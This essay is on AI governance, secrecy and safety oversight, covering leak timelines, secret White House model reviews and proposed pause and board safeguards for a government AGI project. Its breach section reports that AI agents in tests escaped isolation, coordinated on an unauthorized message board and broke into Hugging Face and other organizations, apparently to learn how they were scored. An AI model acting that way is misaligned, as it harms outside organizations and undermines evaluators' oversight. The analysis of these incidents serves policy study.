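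A broad secrecy law could last far longer than the emergency that prompted it. Congress wrote a secrecy clause into the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and has kept it for eighty years. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) regards the Act as a ready precedent for restricting sensitive AI research, but urges policymakers to consider the legal implications before regulation begins. Legislators working in a damaged capital would have little time to do that.

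### How long would a secret last?

Ord thinks research on AI safety and control has to proceed alongside work on making AI more powerful, rather than wait until just before AI reaches general intelligence, as some people have suggested. Based on the success of Soviet spying, he argues that even a project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving the leader almost no time for safety work.

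Ord's own dates suggest a wider range of delays. The Soviets had a summary of the MAUD report about two months after it was completed, but they learned of the plutonium bomb almost three years after American physicists had thought of it. Soviet spies had little access to the American work at first, so the longer delay may reflect when the spying began rather than how well the Americans kept the secret.

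A rival also needs time to use what it steals. The Soviet Union took almost four years to get from a detailed bomb design to a test. A project that leaves safety until last therefore has the time before a leak, plus the time its rival needs to exploit it, to finish its safety work. For AI, exploiting the leak could take days if the rival has stolen the weights and already has chips, or months if it has stolen a training method.

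Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining safety work takes 12 months and a rival needs six months to use a stolen method. If the method leaks after two months, the rival catches up in the eighth month, four months before the safety work is finished. If it leaks after two years, the leader finishes the safety work 18 months before the rival catches up. Ord's conclusion therefore does not follow at the slow end of his range. But a project's managers would not know whether a spy had already copied their work, or whether 12 months would be enough for the safety work, so his advice is still sensible as a precaution.

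A catastrophe could lengthen the second period. A rival whose data centers had burned down could do little with stolen model weights until it found more chips. If the catastrophe spared the rival, leaks would matter as much as before, and the damaged country would probably have fewer people to catch spies.

### The reports on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* reports that OpenAI confirmed this the next day and said about a week later that the models had also targeted three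 other companies.

Two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

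Other developers can use these details to check whether agents in their own tests can communicate. Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged Anthropic to come forward, but does not prove it.

If the AI work had been classified, Hugging Face could still have announced a break-in, because it owned its own network records, but it might never have learned who was responsible. OpenAI's report drew on information about how AI agents get past security, which a defense project would have an obvious reason to withhold. METR and Redwood would have needed clearances to investigate and permission to publish. Anthropic's disclosure might have stayed inside the government if Anthropic had belonged to the same project. The public would then have known only that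 an unidentified attacker had broken into a company.

The independent reports appeared about six weeks after the attack. By contrast, the exact details of the Castle Bravo miscalculation were still secret sixty years after that test. A defense project could share such findings internally much sooner, but only with people who had the right clearance.

The breach also supports part of Aschenbrenner's case. Agents in a data center with no outside connection could not have reached Hugging Face, provided the isolation worked. Better isolation would protect outsiders from similar accidents whether or not the developer published its test results.

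### Unpublished rules in Washington

The American government has become more secretive about AI safety without a military takeover or a new classification law. The presidential order of June 2026 gave officials 60 days to finish a framework for reviewing new models before release. The Standard reports that the deadline passed on 1 August without a public announcement. Officials then met six large technology companies to settle a review process that reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of the weights.

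Semafor's *View* reports that the White House discussed its cybersecurity risk-assessment framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* that lawmakers have criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc."

Semafor notes that regulators do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, but it partly defends the White House. It argues that nobody knows enough to certify a model as safe, and that the review is mainly useful for giving officials early notice of what is coming. Officials would want to keep information about cyberattacks and defenses private in any case. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some test results secret, but a less convincing one for keeping the general rules secret, because publishing them would let outside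 researchers point out what they miss.

The government's main testing body has also become less visible. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called CAISI, belongs to the civilian Commerce Department. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models in June. Documents released by OpenAI and Anthropic with several recent models list weaknesses found by Britain's AI Security Institute, but none found by CAISSI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISSI missed those weaknesses or reported its findings privately.

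The US center for AI safety is small and says little publicly. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think the center might gain influence and money. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three of the center's senior officials will move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

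Under the voluntary September accord, companies committed to internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The external audits could continue inside a secret project if the auditors had clearances, because auditors can find faults without publishing them. The accord does not give the auditors legal power to stop anything.

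### Seven safety features for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what rules a project would need if the US government took direct control of developing AGI. After interviewing experts, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features, without taking a position on whether the government should take control.

The first is a set of rules for reporting bad news. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Urgent warnings would use a channel like CRITIC, the government's system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who thought the work was unsafe could appeal anonymously to an expert panel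 through a representative.

Her second feature is a procedure for stopping training. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately by telling one designated person, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not persuade them. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the president could also order a halt. Before each new stage, technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe.

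A civilian-led board of technical experts would judge these safety cases and could refuse permission to train or use a model. Congress would give the board this power by law, whereas the four physicists who advised on using the atomic bomb could only make recommendations. An audit team would check that the project followed its own rules, while a separate team estimated the risk of disaster at each stage.

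The other three features concern rivals and AI's role in research. An intelligence division, separate from the people building the models, would track foreign progress and plan for crises such as the theft of weights. The separation is meant to keep anyone who wants faster development from exaggerating a rival's lead. A laboratory outside the main project would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. Finally, the board would limit how much AI systems could speed up AI research. If AI made research 30 times faster, Hastings-Woodhouse reasons, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

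These rules would give people who understand a hazard the power to stop work, much as Rickover's methods did for naval reactors. But reactor engineers knew far more about what could go wrong than AI developers do. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. The Department of War would find such a rule hard to accept, since in its January memorandum it treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

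### Would one project be easier to stop?

A company that pauses AI development alone risks falling behind its competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project could set a single set of thresholds for pausing, without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it.

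The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current path, is less optimistic about such a project. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four possible futures. In one, a US national project, the government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher count a "centralized ability to implement safeguards" among the project's advantages and rate its risk of misuse as low, compared with high if private companies continue under light regulation.

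However, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both futures. They think a national project would increase the risks of war and of a permanent authoritarian government from medium to high. These ratings are their own judgments, but they show why the power to stop may not be enough. A president who could halt every American training run might refuse for fear of China. Barnett and Scher therefore want countries to build the means for an international halt.

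A single project would also remove the checks that rivals provide. Competing laboratories test different methods, hire each other's dissatisfied employees and have reasons to expose each other's failures. If they all worked for one ministry, a researcher who thought the work unsafe would have no other leading laboratory in the country to join, and a mistaken safety threshold would apply to every laboratory.

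A rough calculation illustrates how having more companies makes it more likely that someone notices a danger but less likely that everyone stops. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 0.5 chance of noticing a danger and, once any of them has raised the alarm, a 0.6 chance of stopping. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. But the chance that all five then stop is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so the chance of a complete halt is also about 0.08. A single project with the same chances would halt with a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

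One project does better here because it needs only one decision to stop. But if a regulator with a 0.6 chance of acting on the warning could order all five companies to stop, the probability would rise to 0.97 × 0.6, or about 0.58. The numbers are invented, and companies that use similar methods might all miss the same danger. Still, the calculation suggests that a government with the power to order a halt could get most of the benefit of central control while several laboratories continue to look for problems. None of these arrangements would stop a foreign rival.

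### Which safeguards would survive a catastrophe?

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her rules for a working government, and most of them depend on people and institutions outside the project. The table lists the main weakness each feature would have if a nuclear war or very severe pandemic had disrupted the United States.

| Safety feature | What it needs | Prospects after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
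| Reporting and dissent | Staff, emergency communications, legal protection | Reports could continue; protection for dissenters would weaken if courts closed |
| Pause procedures | A person on site with authority to stop a run | Good for short pauses; longer ones need senior officials |
| Expert board | A law, appointments and qualified civilians | Poor unless the board already existed and had substitutes |
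| Audit and risk estimates | Independent specialists with access | Internal team might survive; outside auditors might not reach the site |
| Intelligence division | Information about rivals | Likely to survive in some form, with worse information |
| Verification laboratory | Chip designers, foreign partners and time | Poor unless the technology was already in use |
| Limits on automated research | Written limits and enough human reviewers | Limits would survive on paper; reviewers might be scarce |

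Congress would be particularly hard to replace quickly. Governors in most states can appoint temporary senators, but House members must be elected. If more than 100 House seats were vacant, federal law would call for special elections within 49 days. A project that began in the first week could therefore operate for nearly two months before a full House could vote on a board to oversee it.

A pandemic might leave these institutions weakened but working. During COVID-19, Congress's auditor reviewed Operation Warp Speed while the program was still running. A deadlier disease could keep auditors and board members at home, without the secure computers they need to read classified documents. Congress could reduce the problem by naming substitute board members in different cities in advance and giving them clearances and secure places to work.

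Protection for people who report dangers is already uncertain. Employees of defense contractors have some legal protection if they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a danger could be difficult to prove for AI, because experts disagree about when and how its risks will appear. Without working courts or inspectors, employees would have to rely on the project's own managers to honor that protection.

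Short deadlines would put pressure even on the safeguards that survived. A technician could still halt a training run, but managers might order it resumed before anyone investigated. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the run could not resume until the board approved a new safety case. If the board could not meet, the run would stay stopped indefinitely under a strict reading of the rule, and a ministry that wanted the model for defense would have a strong reason to set the rule aside. To avoid this, Congress could name a small emergency panel in advance, with at least one technical expert from outside the project, and require its consent before training resumed.
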